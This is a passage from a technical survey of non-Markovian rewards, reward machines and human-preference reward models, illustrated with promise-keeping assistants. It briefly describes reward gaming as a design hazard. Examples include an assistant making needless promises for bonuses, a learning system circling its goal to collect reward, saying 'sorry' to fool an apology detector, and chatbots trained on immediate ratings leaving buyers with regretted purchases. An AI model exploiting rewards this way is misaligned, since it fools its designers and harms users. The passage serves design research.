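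To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. But Alice has to know Bob's environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

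The 2021 theorem claims only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate it as if every finite environment had such a set. An environment with only one state is a counterexample to this stronger claim, because Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

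How serious these limits are depends on what it means to express a task. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if Alice wants one particular policy, which picks a definite action in each state, she can always give a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. But she then has to work out the right behaviour herself, which is usually what she wanted Bob to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, hold that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. A reward that ranks only the best policy correctly might favour the wrong one among those that training does find.

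More tasks can be expressed by using several rewards, each with a minimum total that an acceptable policy must reach. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that every policy always takes the same action in the same state and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one.

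For the two-state task, Miura's thresholds require the discounted number of times Bob takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8. If Bob alternates between the states and the discount factor is 0.9, taking action 2 in only one state gives 4.7 or 5.3, which is within the range. Never taking it gives 0 and always taking it gives 10, which are both outside the range.

However, the thresholds apply to expected totals, so Bob could pass by tossing a coin once and then taking either action 1 forever or action 2 forever, depending on the result. His expected total would be 5, although both policies are unacceptable. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range. If such a goal applied to the total Bob actually reaches, he would fail whichever way the coin landed.

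### Several goals and attitudes to risk

Designers often have several goals, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of them. This excludes judging a policy by whichever goal it serves worst. If each action adds one unit to either of two goals, and only the lower total counts, the best action depends on which total is lower so far. Someone who wants family and work to get equal attention over a year has this kind of preference.

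Risk aversion creates a similar problem. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone prefers a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. If they value a history at the square root of its total reward, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. But if they had received 100 earlier, they would gamble, because the certain 5 would bring the history's value to 10.25 and the gamble would bring it to 10.27 on average. The four standard axioms hold, but the earlier reward has reversed a preference about what comes next, which violates the fifth.

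Bowling and colleagues discuss a system that is penalized for variance in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. If the score is the average total minus 3 times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1.

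Bowling and colleagues trace this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. A Markovian reward could then produce the same behaviour, but the preference would still violate independence. Because it ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, independence requires it to rank a coin toss between 2 and 1 above a certain 1 too, but it ranks the coin toss below.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what a system could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A user who wants an assistant to keep their options open has a similar preference. Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards usually can't express such tasks. Even a reward that depends on the whole history would also need a model of the environment, because a history includes only what the system did, not what else it could have done.

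Goals can conflict simply because their discount factors differ. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a procrastinator for whom each day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
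|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan will again be to play that day and start work the next. So the procrastinator plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

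Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. When goals can have different discount factors, no combined preference that ignores history can satisfy the standard axioms, stay consistent over time, give every goal some influence, and rank two options equally whenever every goal does. The fifth axiom fails because a day's delay halves the value of later play but leaves later work with 90% of its value, so no single γ fits both. The same problem arises when a household robot serves two people who differ in patience.

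Pitis solves this by letting the weight on each goal shrink at that goal's own rate. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play followed by work now scores 2.68, while starting work scores 2.70, so the procrastinator keeps to the plan. The system must store only one number for each goal, but the combined reward is not Markovian, even though both original rewards were.

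Under this kind of consistency, the first day's preferences govern all later ones. Pitis therefore also considers letting the old weights fade. Over the first ten days of one simulation, the procrastinator comes to value occasional play. Without fading, the best plan is to play once and then work forever. When the old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, the procrastinator plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. How fast the weights should fade depends on how much authority a past plan should have, which Bradley and Kauppinen disagree about in Don's case.

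### Koopmans and later extensions

The fifth axiom has a precursor in economics. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans studied preferences over endless streams of consumption with no uncertainty. His separability conditions require that a preference between two first periods doesn't depend on what follows, and that a preference between two futures doesn't depend on the first period. His stationarity condition requires that if two streams have the same first period, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking.

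Along with some technical conditions, these imply that the value of a stream depends only on its first period and the value of the rest:

u(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(x₁, u(x₂, x₃, …))

The formula in the Markov reward theorem is the special case in which V multiplies the value of the rest by a number and adds a reward. Koopmans's conditions alone allow other forms of V, and this one comes from applying similar conditions to lotteries and assuming independence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note the resemblance between stationarity and memorylessness. Velleman's election example conflicts directly with the requirement that a preference between two futures not depend on what came before.

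Two recent extensions relax the theorem in different ways. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity assumption. Each reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only when the earlier ones tie. If the first number measures safety and the second measures ordinary reward, even a tiny increase in the risk of disaster outweighs any gain in ordinary reward.

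Such rewards could express a strong version of Velleman's suggestion that no amount of happiness can make up for certain turns in a life's story. (A weaker version, which puts a ceiling on the value of a life of wasted effort, is compatible with continuity.) But Shakerinava and colleagues still assume memorylessness, so an election win that followed years of campaigning gets the same reward as one that came by luck.

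*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) drops memorylessness instead. Preferences may depend on the whole history, and Haskell asks how little of it a system needs to remember in a task of fixed length. Haskell merges two histories when they end in the same state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both still hold after any further step the histories share. Under conditions that include consistency over time, Haskell proves that no smaller memory is enough to evaluate plans one step at a time. For example, if it makes no difference which towns a politician campaigned in, histories that differ only in the towns merge, but histories with a campaign stay separate from those without one.

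## Giving the reward a memory

The only part of the past that matters to Maya's choice is whether she promised Ben the ticket, so a designer can make the reward Markovian by adding that fact to the description of the present. The reward can then be 1 for giving the ticket to Ben if she promised it to him, and 1 for giving it to Chloe if she didn't.

The added fact is a memory state, a summary of the past that goes alongside the current state. The designer must be able to work out both the new memory and the reward from the old memory and the latest step:

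new memory = f(old memory, latest step)

reward = g(old memory, latest step)

Some obvious summaries of the past can't be updated using only their old value and the new day. Suppose a reward depends on whether today is better than the average day so far. If the average is 50 and today is worth 80, the new average is 65 if there was one earlier day but 53 if there were nine. The memory therefore has to hold the number of days as well as the average.

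Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that the learning system needs access to the memory too. Without it, Maya's assistant would earn 1 for recommending Ben the first time and 0 the second, but the two choices would look the same and it couldn't learn to tell them apart.

### What different values require

The table lists some of the values discussed so far, ordered by what the memory must hold. The numbers are for well-being with ten possible levels, and they exclude the first step, when there is no earlier level.

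| Value | What the memory holds | Memory states | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Nothing | 1 | The current level |
| Gains and losses | The previous level | 10 | The current level, plus a share of any rise or minus a share of any fall |
| Peak and end | The highest and latest levels | 55 | The change in the average of the two |
| A promise | Which of a few events have happened | 4 | A penalty if the deadline passes without delivery |
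| Redemption | What events meant and which led to which | No fixed number | No general rule |

Tracking the peak and the latest level takes 55 states rather than 100 because the latest level can't be above the peak. For the discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8 and 4, the peak-end scores after each rating are 2, 5, 8 and 6, so the changes are 2, 3, 3 and −2, which add up to 6. The last change depends only on the peak of 8, the previous rating of 8 and the new rating of 4, so the designer doesn't need to store the 2 and the 5.

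Tracking a promise takes fewer states than tracking peak and end, but the memory has to record events instead of levels, and somebody has to decide whether an event has happened. Redemption is even harder to track, because on the day of Ding's divorce nobody knows which of its lessons will later help his career, so nobody can tell what to store. A full record would lose nothing, but the reward would then have to depend on an interpretation of the whole record.

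### A reward machine for one promise

A reward machine is a memory with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the simplest kind by a set of events and five components:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the state in which the machine starts
- F, a set of final states, after which there are no more rewards
- δᵤ, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and set of events
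- δᵣ, a rule that gives the reward for each current state and set of events

A separate labelling function determines which events occur at each step. In the main example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 if the machine's state records that the robot has picked up coffee, and 0 if not. A machine with one state can represent any Markovian reward.

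A machine that tracks a promise can have four states (none, outstanding, kept and broken) and four events (promise, deliver, release and deadline). The kept and broken states are final.

| Current state | Promise | Deliver | Release | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outstanding | None | None | None |
| Outstanding | Outstanding | Kept | None | Broken, with a reward of −5 |

All other rewards are 0. If delivery and the deadline fall on the same step, we can count the promise as kept. "Release" should count only if it comes from the person who received the promise, so the labelling function has to check who is speaking.

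Suppose an assistant promises a user a summary by Friday. It delivers the summary before the deadline in one history and after the deadline in the other.

| Step | On time | State | Reward | Late | State | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise | Outstanding | 0 | Promise | Outstanding | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | Outstanding | 0 | Nothing | Outstanding | 0 |
| 3 | Deliver | Kept | 0 | Deadline | Broken | −5 |
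| 4 | Deadline | Kept | 0 | Deliver | Broken | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | | | −5 |

Both histories contain the same events, and the user ends up with the summary in both. A plain sum with a fixed reward for each event would score them equally. If the user had released the assistant at step 2, the machine would have returned to the state "none", and the deadline would have had no effect.

### Paying for completed patterns

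Unlike a penalty for broken promises, a bonus for kept ones would encourage the assistant to make trivial promises. Suppose nobody needs a particular promise, and keeping it lowers the assistant's reward by 1.

| | Bonus of 5 for keeping | Penalty of 5 for breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a needless promise and keeps it | 4 | −1 |
| Makes a needless promise and breaks it | 0 | −5 |

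Once an assistant has made a promise, keeping it scores 4 points more than breaking it under either reward. The two rewards differ in whether the promise is worth making. An assistant that makes and keeps 20 needless promises scores 80 with the bonus and −20 with the penalty.

*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) gives a philosophical basis for the penalty. If you know you can't walk someone's dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise to, but being able to walk it gives you no reason to make the promise. Similarly, lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it. Frick describes the reason behind promises as a reason to make the whole conditional "if you promise, you keep the promise" true. This gives you a reason not to make a promise you can't keep, and a reason to keep one you have made and can't undo.

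The assistant loses 5 for breaking a promise, so it delivers on any outstanding promise and doesn't make one it couldn't keep.

Frick compares having children to making promises to explain why we might have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. A reply, *Against conditional beneficence*, rejects the analogy on the grounds that people have positive value, but agrees that breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is neutral. It also points out that "if p then q" is logically equivalent to "not both p and not-q", so "if you make a promise, keep it" means "don't make a promise and fail to keep it", which is the combination the machine penalises. A penalty is not enough if the designer thinks a friendship or a finished project has positive value in itself, as the reply claims people do, because a penalty for abandoning one gives nobody a reason to start one.

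Useful promises need a separate reward. Suppose delivering a promised reminder adds 3 for its value to the user and subtracts 1 for the delivery, while failing subtracts only the penalty of 5. Promising is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 29%. The machine also has a loophole, because an assistant that can't deliver avoids the penalty of 5 if the user releases it from the promise. Asking once for release is considerate, but the designer may need to discourage repeated requests.

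Bonuses for completed patterns cause trouble outside promises too. *ELLA* (2021) describes a system by Randløv and Alstrøm that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal, collecting reward repeatedly. The ELLA method therefore caps the bonus each subtask can earn in a single attempt. A similar cap would still leave one of the 20 needless promises. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also notes that rewarding each milestone only once prevents repeated collection but can still change which histories score highest.

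A designer might also want to reward making amends. The machine could have a fifth state, repaired, which follows broken when the assistant apologises and makes up for the harm. If reaching this state earns 3, breaking a promise and repairing it totals −2, which is better than leaving it broken and worse than keeping it. If it earned 6, the total would be 1, and the assistant would do best to break its promises and then make amends.

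Portmore's view places this limit on the value of redeeming a sacrifice. Liu's proposal satisfies it too, because redemption never makes a bad period count in the life's favour.

### Keeping the memory small

A single machine that tracks ten promises needs a state for every combination, or 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Ten separate four-state machines have only 40 states in total, and the designer can add up their rewards if what happens to one promise doesn't affect the reward for another. If breaking a second promise to the same person carries a larger penalty than breaking the first, one machine has to track both promises.

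Even with separate rewards, the assistant still needs the state of every machine, because when two promises fall due at the same hour, the best action depends on both. But it can receive the states as ten short entries instead of a single number between 1 and 1,048,576.

The designer can also merge states that always lead to the same future rewards. In the original machine, a promise brings no further reward after it is kept or broken, so those two states can become one. Ten promises then have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Merging these states doesn't work if the assistant can later make amends, because it matters which promises it broke. If the ten promises are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, and the original four states give 286 combinations.

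Some values require counting. Suppose someone wants to divide the days of a year equally between family and work. The memory has to store the difference between the two totals so far, which can be anything from −365 to 365, so a machine with 731 states is enough. With no time limit, no finite machine would be enough, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note about counting in general, but a memory state that is a number would still work.

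### Specifying the pattern in logic

Designers can describe the pattern they care about and let an algorithm build the memory. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, proposed attaching rewards to formulas of temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "previously" and "since". Their algorithm converts a decision problem with such rewards into an equivalent one with Markovian rewards.

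Thiébaux and colleagues (2006), in *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, explain a version of this logic that refers only to the past. "A since B" is true if B was true at some point and A has been true ever since. For a promise with a single deadline, the penalty could be:

deadline and ((no delivery and no release) since promise): −5

They also list patterns from Bacchus and colleagues, such as rewarding only the first response to each command, or only responses within a certain number of steps. These are also bonuses for completed patterns, but if the user gives the commands, they are safer than a bonus for kept promises because the assistant can't create more commands by itself. It might still learn to encourage unnecessary requests.

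This logic is slightly less expressive than reward machines. For example, it can't express a reward for doing something an even number of times in a row, which takes a machine only two states. Translation can also produce very large machines. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, describe a related logic whose formulas always translate into finite machines. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. If a formula of length n needed exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, one of length 5 would need over four billion. In practice, they say, the machines are often quite small.

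### Learning the machine and recognising events

When the designer has rewards but no reward machine, a system can try to infer one from experience, but noisy rewards make this difficult. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a mining game where a player must find equipment, then ore, then the market, where prices vary. The same sequence of events might earn 0.95 once and 1 the next time, which no ordinary reward machine can reproduce. Their stochastic machines assign each transition a probability distribution over a range of rewards. Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine that fits the observed rewards within a known margin of error.

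Corazza and colleagues ran each method ten times in the mining game and in a farming game. Their algorithm learned the best behaviour in both. An earlier method designed for exact rewards timed out because it kept inferring larger machines to explain the noise. When they removed the noise, all the methods did equally well.

Errors in recognising events are a different problem, because a single false report can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a probability for each state. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the latest step included the promised delivery. A detector reports 90% of real deliveries, but also falsely reports a delivery in 5% of steps without one. If it reports a delivery, the probability that the assistant has kept the promise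 is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If the deadline then passes with no further information, the expected penalty is about 1.7, rather than the 0 for a kept promise or the 5 for a broken one. The method learned machines from noisy reports and performed about as well as methods with handmade machines.

The method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) goes further by learning the events and the machine together, from images or positions and the rewards that followed. Over five runs per task, it generally outperformed recurrent neural networks, which learn their own summary of the past. Its advantage was clearest in tasks that included something to avoid. Allowing 5 or 30 machine states made little difference, but the researchers gave the system the correct number of event types, which a designer would often not know.

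All three methods infer a machine from existing rewards, so they can find that breaking a promise carries a penalty of 5 but not whether it should. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an instruction in ordinary language. A language model proposes the relevant events and writes the machine, and a model that can interpret images detects which events have occurred. The language model made ten attempts at each of twelve tasks, and 114 of the 120 machines were correct and the other six were malformed.

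They then tested the rewards by training policies with events and machines written by experts. The table shows the success rate on four tasks. The comparison methods either imitated recorded behaviour or used the image model to judge the whole task.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine with the image model's labels | Machine with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit six objects in a required colour order | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
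| Close a drawer and window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The machine helped in all twelve tasks. In the drawer task, labelling errors accounted for most of the remaining failures, because the image model was bad at recognising closed drawers and windows. In the last task, correct labels barely helped, so labelling was not the main difficulty.

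Treating every label as certain reduced success in the drawer task to 0.16. Small error rates matter because errors accumulate. If a detector makes a mistake on 2% of steps, it has a 64% chance of making at least one in 50 steps.

### When the reward arrives late

Many rewards of this kind come only when the whole pattern is complete. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) attributes this to formulas that are either true or false, which often give no feedback on partial progress. A system that learns by trial and error may never complete a long pattern by chance.

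In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) used a small grid world to measure the effect of intermediate rewards for getting closer to the next event. Without these rewards, their system scored 0.94 out of 1 on visiting three objects in order but 0.00 on visiting six in a required colour order. With them, it scored 1.00 on the first task and 0.94 on the second.

They added these rewards using potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. With a discount factor of 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate levels do in Glasgow's formula. Suppose an outstanding promise has a potential of −2 and the other states have 0. Making a promise then gives a reward of −2, keeping it gives 2, and breaking it gives −3. The totals are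 still 0 for a kept promise and −5 for a broken one. The assistant gets a positive reward for keeping a promise but still gains nothing overall from making needless ones.

Shaping speeds up learning but can't correct a badly chosen discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise thirty steps later counts for only about 0.2 when the promise is made. An assistant that immediately gains 1 by pleasing the user would make the promise even if it knew it couldn't keep it. Shaping wouldn't change this, because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer would have to raise the discount factor or the penalty.

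*Tev* (2026) changes the goal to give more feedback on long tasks. It rewards each change in a measure of progress that reaches 1 only when the work passes its final check. Any successful attempt outscores any failed one, but failed attempts earn more the further they get. This partial credit makes sense if half a summary is better than none, but less sense for a promise to phone someone, where finding the number and not calling is no better than forgetting.

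### Deciding what counts

The events in these experiments are mostly physical, such as reaching a red triangle or opening a drawer. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for labels by letting the machine's rules refer directly to the state of the environment. This would work for a deadline, which depends on the time, but not for an apology. "I'm sorry you feel that way" contains the right words, but many people would not accept it as an apology. If the detector responds to the word "sorry", an assistant can earn the reward for making amends just by saying it.

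Li and colleagues acknowledge that a formal language is precise only about how events combine, and that the events themselves can still be ambiguous. A designer can easily add a "redeemed" event to a machine, but the labelling function then has to determine when that event has occurred. In the standard definition, that function takes only one step at a time as input. When Ayumi takes a job as a music teacher, nothing in that step shows that she gave up eight years for songwriting or that her training helped her get the job. The machine would need earlier states for the sacrifice and the training, and someone would have to judge whether the training was indispensable to the job, as Liu requires.

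That judgement also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no record of events contains. Two careful people could read the same full account of Ayumi's life and disagree about how far teaching redeems her sacrifice. A designer who can't write down the rule could instead ask many people to compare whole histories, then train a reward model on their answers so that it learns which information about the past to keep.

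## Learning the value of a history from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the classic way to train a reward model on comparisons, using Atari games and simulated robots. They showed contractors two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network gave each step of a clip a reward, and the score R of the clip was the sum of these rewards. The probability that a person chooses clip A over clip B then depends on the difference between the two scores:

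P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

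Adding up rewards across steps is an assumption about how people judge, and learning from comparisons doesn't require it. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that leaving out discounting could mean assuming the person doesn't care when things happen in a clip. They also note that a reward could depend on everything observed so far, although in their Atari experiments it depended only on the last four observations. The assumption probably does little harm in a two-second clip, but researchers have kept it for other tasks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) observes that most later methods follow the 2017 approach closely. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects people's reasons for their choices but still adds up a prediction for each step.

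### A preference that no sum can fit

Suppose each step of a clip is poor, fair or good, and 80% of people prefer a clip that goes poor, fair, good to one that goes good, fair, poor. Both clips contain the same three steps, so their total rewards are equal whatever reward the network assigns to each step. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip therefore stays at 50%, however many comparisons the designer collects.

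The problem goes away if the score also depends on the previous level, which takes only a little memory. If the three levels are worth 1, 2 and 3, and we add a share k of every rise and subtract the same share of every fall, as in Glasgow's formula, the rising clip scores 6 + 2k and the falling clip 6 − 2k. For people to choose the rising clip 80% of the time, its lead of 4k must be about 1.39, so k is about 0.35.

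In other cases, the summed model learns the wrong rule. Suppose people compare histories in which Maya gives her ticket to Ben with histories in which she gives it to Chloe. In 80% of the pairs she has promised it to Ben in both histories, and in the rest she has made no promise. Everyone chooses Ben when there is a promise and Chloe when there isn't. When there is a promise, the reward for making it is added to both histories, so it cancels. The model fits these choices best by scoring giving the ticket to Ben 1.39 higher than giving it to Chloe, so it recommends Ben even when Maya has made no promise. Its predictions match people's choices in 80% of the pairs, and a designer might easily blame the other 20% on careless raters.

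### Choices that look ahead

People may also prefer a rising clip because they expect something good to follow it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the values of a clip's first and last states influenced people's choices independently of the rewards in between. The study proposes a model based on regret, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the score of a clip becomes

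sum of rewards + value of the last state − value of the first state

where the value of a state is the most reward the system could still collect from there.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 when it reaches a goal. In one clip it moves from five steps away to two steps away, and in the other it moves from two steps away to five. The rewards in each clip sum to −3. The value of being two steps away is 8 and the value of being five steps away is 5, so the first clip scores −3 + 8 − 5 = 0 and the second scores −3 + 5 − 8 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that almost everyone will choose the first clip.

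This formula has the same form as Glasgow's with equal weights, but its last two terms measure what the robot can still gain. The robot's reward is Markovian, and the only error was assuming that people choose between clips by their summed reward. A designer who fitted a history-dependent reward to the same choices could build in a preference for improvement that nobody has. Telling people that nothing happens after the clip may not prevent this.

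### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

Other methods let the reward depend on the past. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, still add up rewards, but each reward also depends on a hidden state that the network updates after every step. This state serves as a memory, and the network has to learn both what to store in it and how to use it. The researchers trained the network on a single number for each whole trajectory instead of on comparisons.

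In one of the five tasks, a treasure is worth something only if the system has already collected a key, but the visible state contains only the system's position. When predicting the total reward for a trajectory, a model that summed independent rewards had an average squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best overall model. The better model's hidden states fell into two separate groups, one with the key and one without, so it had learned to track whether the system had the key.

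Another of their models evaluated the history so far and calculated each reward as the change in that evaluation, like the reward r(t; h) that Bowling and colleagues define. In the key task, it predicted totals slightly better than the best overall model, with an error of 0.36. But its error on individual rewards was 0.010, close to the 0.011 of the model without memory and much higher than the best overall model's 0.001. Early and colleagues think this is probably because training never corrected the individual rewards directly. Differences between evaluations give exact rewards when the evaluation is right, but a network trained only on scores for complete histories can be unreliable on unfinished ones.

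The labels in these experiments came from programs with a known rule, and the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough. They did test the effect of wrong labels by swapping labels between trajectories. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human comparisons, which they made themselves. Their score for a clip is a weighted sum:

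R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each reward depends on the steps up to that point, while each weight depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. A later event can therefore change how much an earlier one counts, as in Liu's account of redemption. The table shows how well simulated robots performed after training with different rewards. The first two columns are normalised scores and the last is a success rate.

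| Source of the reward | Mazes | Walking and hopping | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, each step judged alone | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8% |
| Learned, with a hidden state | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7% |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6% |

The advantage was largest in the mazes, where the robot's direction of travel matters, and small when the robot handled objects. Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to teach a robot double backflips, which require keeping count of the rotations. A robot with a per-step reward failed to learn them.

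Kim and colleagues trained the robots on the rewards r without the weights w, so the robots maximised a different total from the one fitted to people's choices. If the weights came from a tendency to remember dramatic moments too vividly, leaving them out corrects an error. But if people gave an early failure less weight because it led to a later success, leaving out the weights removes the value that a holist cares about.

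### Raters with different standards

A large group of raters may not share a standard the way a small research team can. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used choices from 100 crowdworkers on maze and locomotion tasks. Their model has four sub-models that can learn different standards, such as a stable gait or fast progress, and it mixes their rewards in proportions that depend on the clip. In the mazes, robots averaged 25.6 with a per-step reward, 48.6 with a single history-dependent model and 55.0 with the mixture.

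Memory didn't help with closing a window, where the per-step reward had the highest success rate, 75.4%, although the other two were within two percentage points. Yuan and colleagues explain that closing a window follows a fixed routine and that raters hardly disagreed about it. In the locomotion tasks, the mixture had almost no advantage over the single history-dependent model when the choices came from ten people, but a clear one when they came from 100.

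The mixture still produces one score for each clip, so it doesn't settle whose standard should count. A single reward fitted to Loewenstein and Prelec's museum visitors, for example, would impose the majority's preference for improvement on everyone else. A separate reward for each user would avoid this, but the designer would have far fewer comparisons to learn each reward from.

Researchers have also combined comparisons with the finite-state machines of the previous section. *RLAF* (2025) uses such a machine instead of human raters to compare histories, then learns a reward from these comparisons. This helps when the designer already knows the pattern, but it can't be used to discover what people value. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead learns the machine from comparisons.

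If people can describe the pattern in words, they may not need comparisons. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write rewards that can depend on the previous subtask as well as the current one. They prove that these rewards can express strictly more than rewards based only on the current state and action. Such rewards can penalise doing two subtasks in the wrong order, but they can penalise breaking a promise made several subtasks earlier only if the state contains a record of the promise.

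### What raters of language models see

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how reward models for language models use the same formula for choices, but with one score for a whole response. The score can depend on whether the last paragraph fulfills a promise made in the first, or whether hardship comes before success in a story, because it doesn't have to be a sum over words.

This method is limited by how much of the history the rater reads and the reward model receives as input. Suppose Maya mentions her promise to Ben on Monday and asks the assistant on Sunday who should get the ticket. A rater who reads only Sunday's exchange can't tell which recommendation is right, and no amount of computing power in the reward model can replace the missing information.

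Researchers have therefore extended the method to longer exchanges. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) and *MUSIC* (2025) deal with conversations of several turns. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations, using each user's long-term history and feedback users write in their own words.

In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 human preference annotations on simulated conversations that mixed text and images. People judged single turns and then whole conversations. Models of people's preferences worked better when trained on judgements of single turns than when trained directly on judgements of whole conversations. One reason may be that a single judgement of a whole conversation doesn't show which turns were good.

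Earlier turns may still matter despite this result, because a person who judges the eighth turn after reading the first seven can penalise it for contradicting a commitment in the second. Judgements of single turns leave out what happens afterwards, such as the eighth turn clearing up a misunderstanding from the third. The conversations were also short (only 42% had five or more turns), so they provide little evidence about histories that last months.

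### Judging after the consequences

Some consequences of a conversation appear only after it ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a larger language model playing the customer. In the standard version, the simulated customer compared two conversations right after making a decision. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned how the decision turned out, for example whether a television had the required resolution.

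They then tested two shopping chatbots with 200 human participants. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Regret was how often people wanted to return what they had bought.

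| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

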